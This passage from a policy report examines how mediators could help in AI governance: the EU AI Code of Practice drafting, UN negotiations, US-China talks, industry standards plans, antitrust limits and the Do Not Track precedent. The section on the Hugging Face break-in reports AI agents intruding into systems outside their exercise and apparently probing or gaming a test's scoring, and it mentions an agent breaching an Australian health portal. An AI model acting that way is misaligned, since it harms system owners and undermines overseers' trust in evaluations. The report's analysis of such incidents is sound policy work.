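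The Commission may also have weakened its own bargaining position. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that officials had made signatures the measure of success, so developers could win concessions by threatening not to sign. They point out that the Commission could have adopted the code without any signatures, possibly in a stricter version, and made it the official benchmark for all developers. This would have been a strong reply to Meta, but probably a risky one in the spring of 2025, when Washington was threatening tariffs over European technology rules.

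### Did developers have privileged access?

Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, published an article on June 30, 2025, shortly before the final text of the code came out. Their main charge was that the Commission had given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. They thought this undermined a process to which about 1,000 participants had given their time.

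Corporate Europe Observatory had already reported that developers met the chairs in dedicated workshops, while everyone else attended large online meetings. The AI Office invited fifteen US companies, among others, to the workshops. In the online meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer, but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

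The complaints continued after publication. In a letter quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a group of European lawmakers, including Benifei, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk. They also wrote that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on these changes. Benifei was less critical elsewhere, saying that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had won enough concessions to have no excuse for ignoring the code.

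The European Commission defended the workshops during the drafting. Its March 2025 page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes developers as the "main addressees" of the code and promises transparency about their discussions with the chairs. The law supports that description, since Article 56 lets developers take part in drawing up a code but lets campaigners and academics only support the process. The promise of transparency is weaker because, according to sources who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission did not share the workshop minutes with all participants as it had promised.

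The chairs could also meet anyone who asked. One of them, the law professor Alexander Peukert, published his appointments online in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. Any mediator could easily copy this safeguard, since it shows who had access without revealing what they said.

Developers had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the companies that build the models. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put developers at around 4 percent of participants and argued that they deserved a larger role. Both complaints had merit, since developers were a small minority in the plenary but had far more direct contact with the chairs than anyone else.

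Separate meetings are common in mediation because parties will not reveal their true limits in front of each other. It also makes sense to spend more time with the people who have to sign. The harder problem is the expectation the AI Office created by inviting about 1,000 participants when a much smaller group did the decisive bargaining. The need for private talks also does not explain why developers should see a final draft that lawmakers had not seen.

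Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that developers' influence over standards and codes could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Oueslati also co-wrote the piece containing the earlier charge, so this paper is not independent support for it.

### Who handles disagreements now?

The chairs' work ended with the final text. Signatories now use the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*, and the aim is for everyone to interpret the code the same way. The Taskforce suits questions that many developers share, such as how much detail a safety report needs.

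The Taskforce is much less suitable for a dispute between one developer and the AI Office. Suppose Anthropic considered its tests of a new model sufficient and the AI Office did not. The Taskforce's chair would come from one of the two sides, and Anthropic would have to argue its case in front of its competitors. Anthropic and the AI Office would probably negotiate directly instead.

These disputes have become more serious since August 2, 2026, when the grace period ended and the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Developers have another year to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. During the grace period, a developer and the AI Office could leave a disagreement open while they looked for a solution. Now the AI Office has to decide whether to pursue it, and when a developer tells the Taskforce about a weakness, it is also telling the regulator.

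The next opportunity to bring in outsiders is the AI Office's review of the code, which it has promised to do at least every two years. The safety chairs asked for independent experts to contribute to these reviews. If the AI Office appoints new chairs, it could ask them to publish a short explanation of each major change, including who argued for it and why the chairs accepted it.

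## Who brokers between governments on AI safety?

Two ambassadors at the United Nations have come closest to mediating between governments on AI. They got the member states to agree on the details of two new bodies that world leaders had promised in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses what the technology can do and what risks it brings. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss how to manage it.

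The President of the General Assembly appointed ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain as co-facilitators in November 2024. They had to work out with the member states what each body would do and how it would run. The president also asked them to involve other interested groups, according to a letter they sent to all members that December (United Nations, 2024). Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* explains that the result would go to the General Assembly for adoption.

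### Six drafts at the UN

After consultations in January and February 2025, the co-facilitators began by circulating a paper limited to points on which they saw broad agreement, according to their covering letter (United Nations, 2025). Their first full draft, on March 19, went further by proposing a committee of 20 experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General and a second body with 40 members, as *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes.

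The co-facilitators revised this draft in May and again in early June. The covering letter for the June version, the United Nations' *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025), explains that they used the members' own edits and added "bridging proposals" where members disagreed. They were mediating when they proposed these terms, because a chair who only ran the meetings would have left the members to resolve those disagreements.

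A third revision followed. In a letter on July 17, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called the fourth revision the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a member objected by 1 p.m. the next day. But *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated August 1, so at least one government had probably objected. It is unclear which one or what it wanted.

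The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on August 26, 2025. It set up a single panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints from a list that the Secretary-General draws up. This gave member states more control over the choice of experts than the March draft had.

The co-facilitators meet most of the four-part test. They sought an agreement, had to bring back a text, and could not impose it. Their neutrality is less certain because each also represented a government with its own interests in AI, and Spain is bound by the EU's AI Act. Unusually, the co-facilitators reported to the General Assembly, which consists of the same governments that were negotiating, so nobody above the parties could read the text and press them to accept it. This limited the co-facilitators' influence, but it meant that no government had to fear what they would tell a superior.

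The dispute was also relatively easy to settle. Resolution 79/325 does not require any country to test a model or delay its release, and a government that disliked the panel could ignore its findings. The negotiations are good evidence that diplomats from smaller countries can broker a text on AI among nearly 200 governments, but much weaker evidence that they could get China or the United States to accept a limit on its own developers.

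### What is a co-chairs' summary worth?

The two new bodies separate fact-finding from diplomacy, much as the Hague conventions did, and neither is tasked with settling disputes. The panel assesses evidence and updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, Assembly president Annalena Baerbock explained at a briefing (United Nations). The Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the official purpose quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

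The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Afterwards they published a summary of the discussions and of "emerging areas of convergence". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the summary's main themes, including unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children.

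In UN practice, a summary of this kind is the chairs' own account of a meeting. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, and it does not commit them to anything. López and Tammsaar could therefore report that views were converging without getting every delegation to approve the sentence. The co-facilitators could not do the same in their resolution. But any government can later say it never agreed with the summary. The summary resembles a mediator's report in form, but the co-chairs had no particular dispute to mediate. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

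### Washington and Beijing talk directly

The United States and China have mostly held their AI talks without a mediator, with mixed results. Their first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

People who attended the meeting remember it differently. Four told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, blamed poor preparation.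 In *From Geneva* (Edelman and Hass, 2026), a podcast with the technology policy scholar R. David Edelman, he called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Six months later, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese government writes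 "AI".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but as of mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

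Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. They announced no major breakthrough on AI, and it is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place separately.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent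 says*. A drone that chooses its own target could break the first rule without breaking the second. Xi was even vaguer, saying that the two countries should ensure AI is always under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a third party, though the governments could have used one quietly. Before the 2024 meeting, a mediator could have carried draft agendas between the delegations until they matched, which is ordinary good offices work. In Shenzhen, a mediator who had to report to both leaders could have written down one version of the military understanding and asked each side to confirm it. But the two leaders may have preferred an understanding that each could describe in his own way, and insisting on a text might have prevented them from reaching one at all.

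### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The Shaikh Group, a professional mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East and North Africa, brought Americans and Chinese together over AI before their governments held their first official meeting on AI. It convened two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, which remained secret until the Financial Times reported on them the following January. The public record is mostly that report and other outlets' retellings of it.

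OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to the talks. The Chinese participants represented Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The AI companies were therefore mostly talking to Chinese academics, who could not make commitments for Chinese companies.

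The retellings differ on the role of governments. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the organisers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, writes only that the White House knew of the planning, while Firstpost reports that all three governments supported the meetings. These versions apparently come from the same unnamed negotiator. The weakest claim, that officials knew about the meetings in advance, is the safest to believe.

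It is not publicly known who paid for the talks, whether the participants agreed on a text, or what anyone told the three governments afterwards. Participants told the Financial Times that the meetings influenced a UN Security Council session on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November, but outsiders cannot verify this. The first meeting took place in the same month as the Security Council session, so the talks had at most a few weeks to influence it.

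The Shaikh Group could not impose anything, but it doesn't seem to have met the other criteria for a reporting mediator. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that the principal aim was to "underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of AI models used around the world, which falls short of brokering an agreement. There is also no sign that the group had a duty to report to anyone.

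### Briefing a government or reporting to it

Diplomats call unofficial talks like these Track II. Several others have brought American and Chinese AI experts together, including a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run for seven years. Edelman, who takes part in it, sees the lack of official status as an advantage. Experts can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome, and officials can later adopt an idea or ignore it.

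When briefings are informal, the organisers decide what to tell officials, and the officials can choose not to respond. Without a shared text, the organisers can also tell Washington and Beijing different things, perhaps without meaning to. If a mandate had required the Shaikh Group to send the same two-page report to the American and Chinese governments within 30 days of each meeting, each government would have known what the other had been told. But the requirement might also have led some of the Tsinghua experts to stay away or repeat official positions.

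Some unofficial talks keep their discussions private but publish the results. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts and former officials met off the record in Beijing to discuss the digital economy, including AI. They then published joint recommendations and a list of the delegates in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The think tank IAPS suggests a similar approach in *International AI safety dialogues*. A published account could show each country that experts in the other are also worried about AI risks. This could help if each side is holding back on safety measures because it assumes the other would not follow. IAPS also suggests naming only some participants so that the rest can speak more freely.

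A published account still has no designated recipient, so neither government has to read or answer it. A formal reporting duty can at least get the result to a particular official by a particular date.

### What an AI treaty says about disputes

Governments could also agree on a mediator in advance by naming one in a treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024 and includes an article on disputes. If two parties disagree about what the convention means or how to apply it, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can also turn to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the treaty's members, which is tasked with helping to settle disputes amicably.

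The convention therefore allows mediation and conciliation but does not name either. It does not specify who would appoint a mediator, how long the talks could last or who would receive a report. If one party refuses every suggestion, nothing further happens. The 1936 treaty among American states, by contrast, set a time limit for mediation and then moved the dispute to conciliation.

The convention would also not cover many of the most serious disputes. It excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. China did not take part in negotiating it.

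More ambitious proposals often start from a different model. Edelman said that delegates at a UN conference in Geneva wanted an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors could determine whether a country was keeping its promises, but somebody would still have to broker those promises.

### Could a smaller country broker between the great powers?

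Costa Rica, Spain, El Salvador and Estonia have already led AI talks that included much larger countries. Proposals from a smaller country might also be received better than Washington's. If Sullivan is right that Chinese officials see a trap in any limit on a capability that the United States proposes, they may consider the same limit more calmly when Costa Rica proposes it.

Smaller countries also have their own reasons to get involved. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia would not necessarily have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. It has an interest in better warnings, but Beijing would not see it as a neutral broker because it is a close American ally.

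The main objection is that great powers will not show an outsider the information that matters. Trump has said he doesn't want to share the American lead in AI with China, and the US tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Triolo thinks even the incident channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. Neither government seems likely to give a Costa Rican ambassador its test results on a model that can attack power grids.

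This objection is convincing for some tasks and much less so for others. Suppose the US wanted to be told within 12 hours whenever an AI agent broke into a foreign computer, while China wanted warnings only about serious damage, with a three-day deadline. A broker could ask each side privately what it would accept. She might then propose warnings within 24 hours for attacks on hospitals and power grids, and a monthly list of everything else. She could do this without seeing a model or a test result.

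Suppose the channel is running when an American AI agent takes a Chinese hospital offline, and Beijing suspects that this was deliberate. The evidence would be in the developer's logs. If the US refused to share them, the broker could report only what each side claimed. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on a method for examining such incidents. Bessent said that the November dialogue would cover shared testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). With an agreed method, each government could give the broker its conclusion without sharing the data, although she would still have to trust that it had followed the method honestly.

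Other specialists doubt that there is much to broker. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. If so, the bargaining range is narrow, and a broker can help the parties find it but cannot make them want a deal. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the US and China must lay the foundation for everyone else. Smaller countries would then have the useful but limited job of preparing agendas and wording for talks the two powers have already decided to hold.

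Private companies build most of the models, which would also make a broker's work between governments harder. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" talks at the UN generally exclude companies. A promise to warn Beijing within 24 hours is of little use if OpenAI waits a week to tell Washington, so each government would need arrangements with its own developers before it could keep the deal.

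## Could a mediator help competing AI companies agree on safety standards?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning a joint body to set AI safety standards in 2026, apparently without a mediator. A mediator could help such rivals, but would face two difficulties that hardly arise between a government and a developer. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and each company has trade secrets it will not show the others.

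### Plans for a standards body

The talks grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, published in July. He proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that sets and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The AI version would test advanced models before release. Industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering a similar agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

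OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Within two weeks, the companies intended to go ahead without federal oversight because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. The new authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, and as of early December there was no reliable report that they had.

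Such an authority would be a private regulator. The published plans do not include anyone to settle disagreements among its members, but they could, since FINRA runs a mediation service for disputes between investors and brokers.

AI companies disagree about whether to coordinate and who should write the rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea in a phone call that summer. He has argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules, as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had not reached a consensus on what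 the standards should be.

A mediator would find the last problem easiest, because the three companies want a standard but disagree about its content. Bringing in Meta would be harder, because someone would first have to find out whether Zuckerberg objects to any common standard or only to one that his competitors control.

### What the White House Accord asks for

Meta has accepted some shared commitments. On September 29, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document is voluntary. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports.

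On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Commitment | Date | Type of role |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Internal audit |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | External audit |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | January 31, 2027 | Self-regulation |
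| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Corporate oversight |

None of these people would mediate between companies. The auditor would report to the board committee, which is a kind of higher body but belongs to the company under review.

The auditors may also be less independent than the title suggests. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document sets no rules on who qualifies as an auditor and does not require companies to publish the results. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke its public promises. But LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says it is unclear whether missing a deadline would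 have any consequences.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and a mediator would fit best in these meetings. Six competitors will have to choose between different tests and thresholds, and nobody has announced a neutral chair.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found certain imminent risks, but only a judge could halt the model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Like the mediators in this report, the evaluators would report without being able to decide, but they would not be asked to bring two sides together.

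### A royal invitation

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, came closest to being a neutral go-between among the developers. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. Ditchley then ran confidential discussions that led to ten principles, published on December 4, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). LaCasse reports that Ditchley drafted the text and that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

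Ditchley seems to meet three parts of the four-part test. It sought an agreement, had no known stake in any one developer, and could not impose anything. The fourth part is a duty to report to a higher body, and there is no sign that Ditchley had one. In *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributed the King's success partly to the glamour of royalty and partly to Britain's position outside the US-China contest.

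The principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. A company can sign them without changing how it tests its models. The talks are therefore fair evidence that rivals will accept a neutral drafter and can finish a general text in about three months, but very weak evidence that they would let a mediator broker an agreement on how many days to test a model.

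### What may rivals agree on?

Suppose Larkfield wants all developers to test a new model for 90 days before release, and its rival Westmere thinks 30 is enough. The mediator, a retired engineer, persuades them to agree on 60. Even if their motives are good, two competitors have agreed to delay their products. Customers will wait for both models, and neither company has to worry that the other will release first.

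Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a promise among developers to slow down could look like a deal to restrict output or innovation. Good safety reasons may not protect such a promise.

Hiring a mediator does not make such a deal lawful either, and the mediator can be fined too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives, gave them sales data and offered to moderate when they quarrelled. The European Commission fined it for its part in their cartels. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2015, although the consultancy did not make or sell additives.

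Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government in September for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was deeply suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption, since together these could protect them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

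Lehane is probably right about talking. Several lawful routes already exist, and they differ in how much they cover:

- **Technical warnings.** In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for AI, but notes that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.
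- **Business review.** Companies can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge it. The head of its antitrust division has said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting.
- **Joint research.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms, and companies that notify the government face single instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial.
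- **A request to government.** US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask for a new rule, though it would not protect a private deal to start following that rule in the meantime.

A mediator can help by keeping these subjects apart. If Larkfield and Westmere were American, the engineer might sort her agenda roughly like this, with a competition lawyer in the room:

| Subject | Legal risk of settling it together | What the engineer does |
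|---|---|---|
| A newly found weakness that affects both models | Low | Lets the companies warn each other directly |
| How to test whether a model can break into networks | Fairly low, if other developers can comment on the test and use it | Holds joint technical meetings |
| Which test result should stop a release | Higher, because a strict limit could shut out a smaller rival | Invites outside comment and suggests a business review |
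| How many days to wait before release | High | Drafts a recommendation to the government |
| Prices, customers and launch dates | Very high | Keeps them out of the talks |

Agreeing on a test is safer than agreeing on a date. If both companies promise to fix certain weaknesses before release, Westmere can still beat Larkfield by fixing them faster, and each still chooses its own launch date. But *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a shared threshold is also dangerous, because a company that helps set it influences whether a competitor's model clears it. The newsletter also notes that US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, which gives careful companies a good reason to seek guidance before agreeing.

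The government should decide the waiting period. Larkfield and Westmere can tell the engineer separately what they would accept, and her report can recommend a 60-day wait for every developer. If the government adopts the recommendation, the rule binds even companies that refused to come to the talks, and officials are accountable for the delay. The engineer also has an obvious recipient for her report, which she would otherwise lack in a dispute between two private companies.

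### Settling facts without giving away secrets

A rival could learn a lot from Larkfield's test results, including what Larkfield's next model can do and where its safeguards fail. Musk has proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release. That would be a strong check, but each company would have to show its rivals what it most wants to hide.

Separate meetings avoid part of this problem. The engineer can look at Larkfield's results in one meeting and Westmere's in another, and pass on only what each company permits. She may discover that the argument over 30 or 90 days is about two different tests, one of which takes longer to run. She can explain that to both without showing either company the other's results.

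If the companies dispute the facts, the mediator can bring in neutral technical experts. The experts could run both tests on an older public model and count the dangerous weaknesses each test finds. If the 30-day test missed nothing serious, Larkfield would have less reason to insist on 90 days. For newer models, the experts could work inside each company and take away only an agreed set of conclusions.

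Her report could then have two parts. The main text would contain the proposed terms and the general findings, such as whether the shorter test missed serious weaknesses. A confidential annex would hold the detailed results, for a few named officials who need to check them. Both companies should be able to point out secrets in the main text before it goes out, but the mandate should give the engineer the final word on what stays in, so that neither company can remove a finding because it is embarrassing.

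This arrangement depends on trust in a small group of people. Many experts who can test advanced models have worked for a developer or would like to, and Larkfield may reasonably object to someone who left Westmere last year. An annex can also leak, or a court may order its release. Companies that expect this will probably show the engineer less.

Amodei wants independent evaluators to have ongoing access to developers' systems, much like employees have. These evaluators could give a mediator facts quickly because they would already know the models. But anyone paid to evaluate Larkfield should not also act as a neutral expert in its dispute with Westmere.

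### Outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, there was good reason not to rely on OpenAI alone for an account of what its agents had done. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published its own investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR almost certainly needed OpenAI's records to do this.

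CNN described the agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. The difference matters when writing a standard, because locking away the answers makes sense against ordinary cheating but may not stop an agent that is trying to find out how the scoring works.

METR's task was to establish facts, not to settle anything between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and its work doesn't imply that the two companies agreed on who was responsible. The investigation shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records and publish useful conclusions within weeks, at least when the company holding the records cooperates and the incident is already public. A company whose failure is still secret has much less reason to let outsiders investigate.

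### The case for private mediation

JAMS, an American company that provides mediators and arbitrators, has used the break-in to argue for mediation between AI companies. Its *AI-on-AI Incidents* proposes joint technical sessions with neutral experts, in which both sides work out a shared account of an incident without putting proprietary details on the public record. The companies would then agree to enforceable commitments, such as better testing and a duty to notify each other when one company's system reaches the other's. JAMS expects this to be faster than a lawsuit and less damaging to a relationship that both companies may need.

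JAMS sells mediation, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal, and it offers no example of an AI dispute settled this way. The argument about remedies is still good. A court can award damages to a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked, but the two companies may care more about preventing the next attack, and their engineers are the ones who can work out how.

The usual objection is that private settlements hide the lessons from everyone else. If two developers find a dangerous flaw in a shared test environment and settle quietly, a third may keep using that environment. JAMS accepts that mediation cannot replace forensic investigations, compulsory reports to regulators or the rights of people outside the talks, but it does not propose that the mediator report to anyone.

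A reporting duty would answer much of the objection. The two companies could keep the payment and their engineering details confidential, while the mediator told a regulator and other developers about the flaw. The companies would have to know about this duty before mediation began. If the mediator decided halfway through to make something public, neither company would have much reason to trust the next mediator.

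### Do Not Track

The closest earlier test of a neutral chair among competing technology companies was in online privacy. Do Not Track was a browser setting that signaled a user's wish not to be tracked across the web. In 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops voluntary technical standards for the web, set up a group to decide how the signal should work and how websites should respond to it.

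Most of the disagreement was over the second question. Advertising companies wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring their ads. Privacy campaigners thought companies should collect much less data about users who had asked not to be tracked. Browser makers had to please their users, but Google and Microsoft also sold advertising.

In November 2012, when the group was badly divided, the W3C appointed Peter Swire as co-chair alongside Matthias Schunter of Intel. Swire was a law professor who had advised President Bill Clinton on privacy, and he did not work for any of the companies involved. He tried to find terms that both advertisers and campaigners could accept.

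The co-chairs had more procedural power than most mediators. W3C groups look for consensus, but when members could not agree on a passage, the chairs could ask for written objections and choose the version with the weakest arguments against it, without counting votes. Members who lost could take a formal objection to the W3C's director, but no one in the organisation could make an advertising company honour the signal.

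The co-chairs' power to decide which text the group worked on was of limited use, because the companies that would have to apply the text could leave. In July 2013, the co-chairs rejected a proposal from the advertising industry as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher, left the group at the end of the month because he no longer expected it to succeed. Swire left in August to join a presidential panel on surveillance, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main industry coalition, withdrew in September.

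Microsoft had made a deal harder in 2012 by announcing, outside the talks, that its next browser would switch Do Not Track on by default. Advertisers had been prepared to honour the signal from the minority of users who chose it, but a default setting could have extended it to a very large share of the public. They refused to treat Microsoft's default as a real choice by users. A chair could not have done much about this, because one company had changed how much advertisers would give up under the agreement while the others were still discussing its terms.

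The advertisers could also carry on much as before without a standard, because the FTC had called for a Do Not Track system but Congress never passed a law requiring one. By contrast, the developers who negotiated the European code would have the same legal duties with or without it. The W3C group went on to publish technical specifications, but too few browsers and websites adopted them as intended. The W3C closed the group in January 2019.

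Do Not Track is a single case about web privacy, and Swire had less than a year. A more patient chair might have kept the advertisers in the talks a little longer, but it is hard to see how any chair could have made them want a standard that would cost them money when the alternative was free. Meta is in a similar position today. No law requires it to join a standards body that its rivals set up, so a mediator would have to offer it something better than staying out.

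## What happens when a complaint about a technology company goes to a government mediation office?

People can complain about Meta to a National Contact Point (NCP), one of the government offices that mediate complaints under the OECD Guidelines, even if Meta stays out of a standards body that its rivals set up. NCPs cannot fine a company or order it to do anything.

The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to businesses on subjects such as human rights, employment, the environment and disclosure. Governments adopted them in 1976 and gave NCPs the job of handling complaints in 2000. There are now NCPs in 52 countries, and their record is much longer than that of any AI body. Very little of that record concerns AI, so most of the evidence comes from disputes about wages, supply chains and human rights.

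### From complaint to follow-up

Suppose a campaign group believes that Larkfield released a model without checking for obvious dangers. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) sets out five steps that such a complaint would go through:

1. **Coordination.** If the complaint involves several countries with NCPs, the offices agree which one will lead.
2. **Initial assessment.** The lead NCP decides whether the issues deserve a closer look. Accepting a complaint does not mean that the NCP believes it.
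3. **Good offices.** The NCP offers to help the group and Larkfield reach an agreement, usually through mediation. Either side can refuse.
4. **Conclusion.** The NCP publishes a final statement. It may recommend changes, and some NCPs add a determination on whether Larkfield observed the Guidelines.
5. **Follow-up.** The NCP checks whether Larkfield has kept to the agreement or acted on the recommendations.

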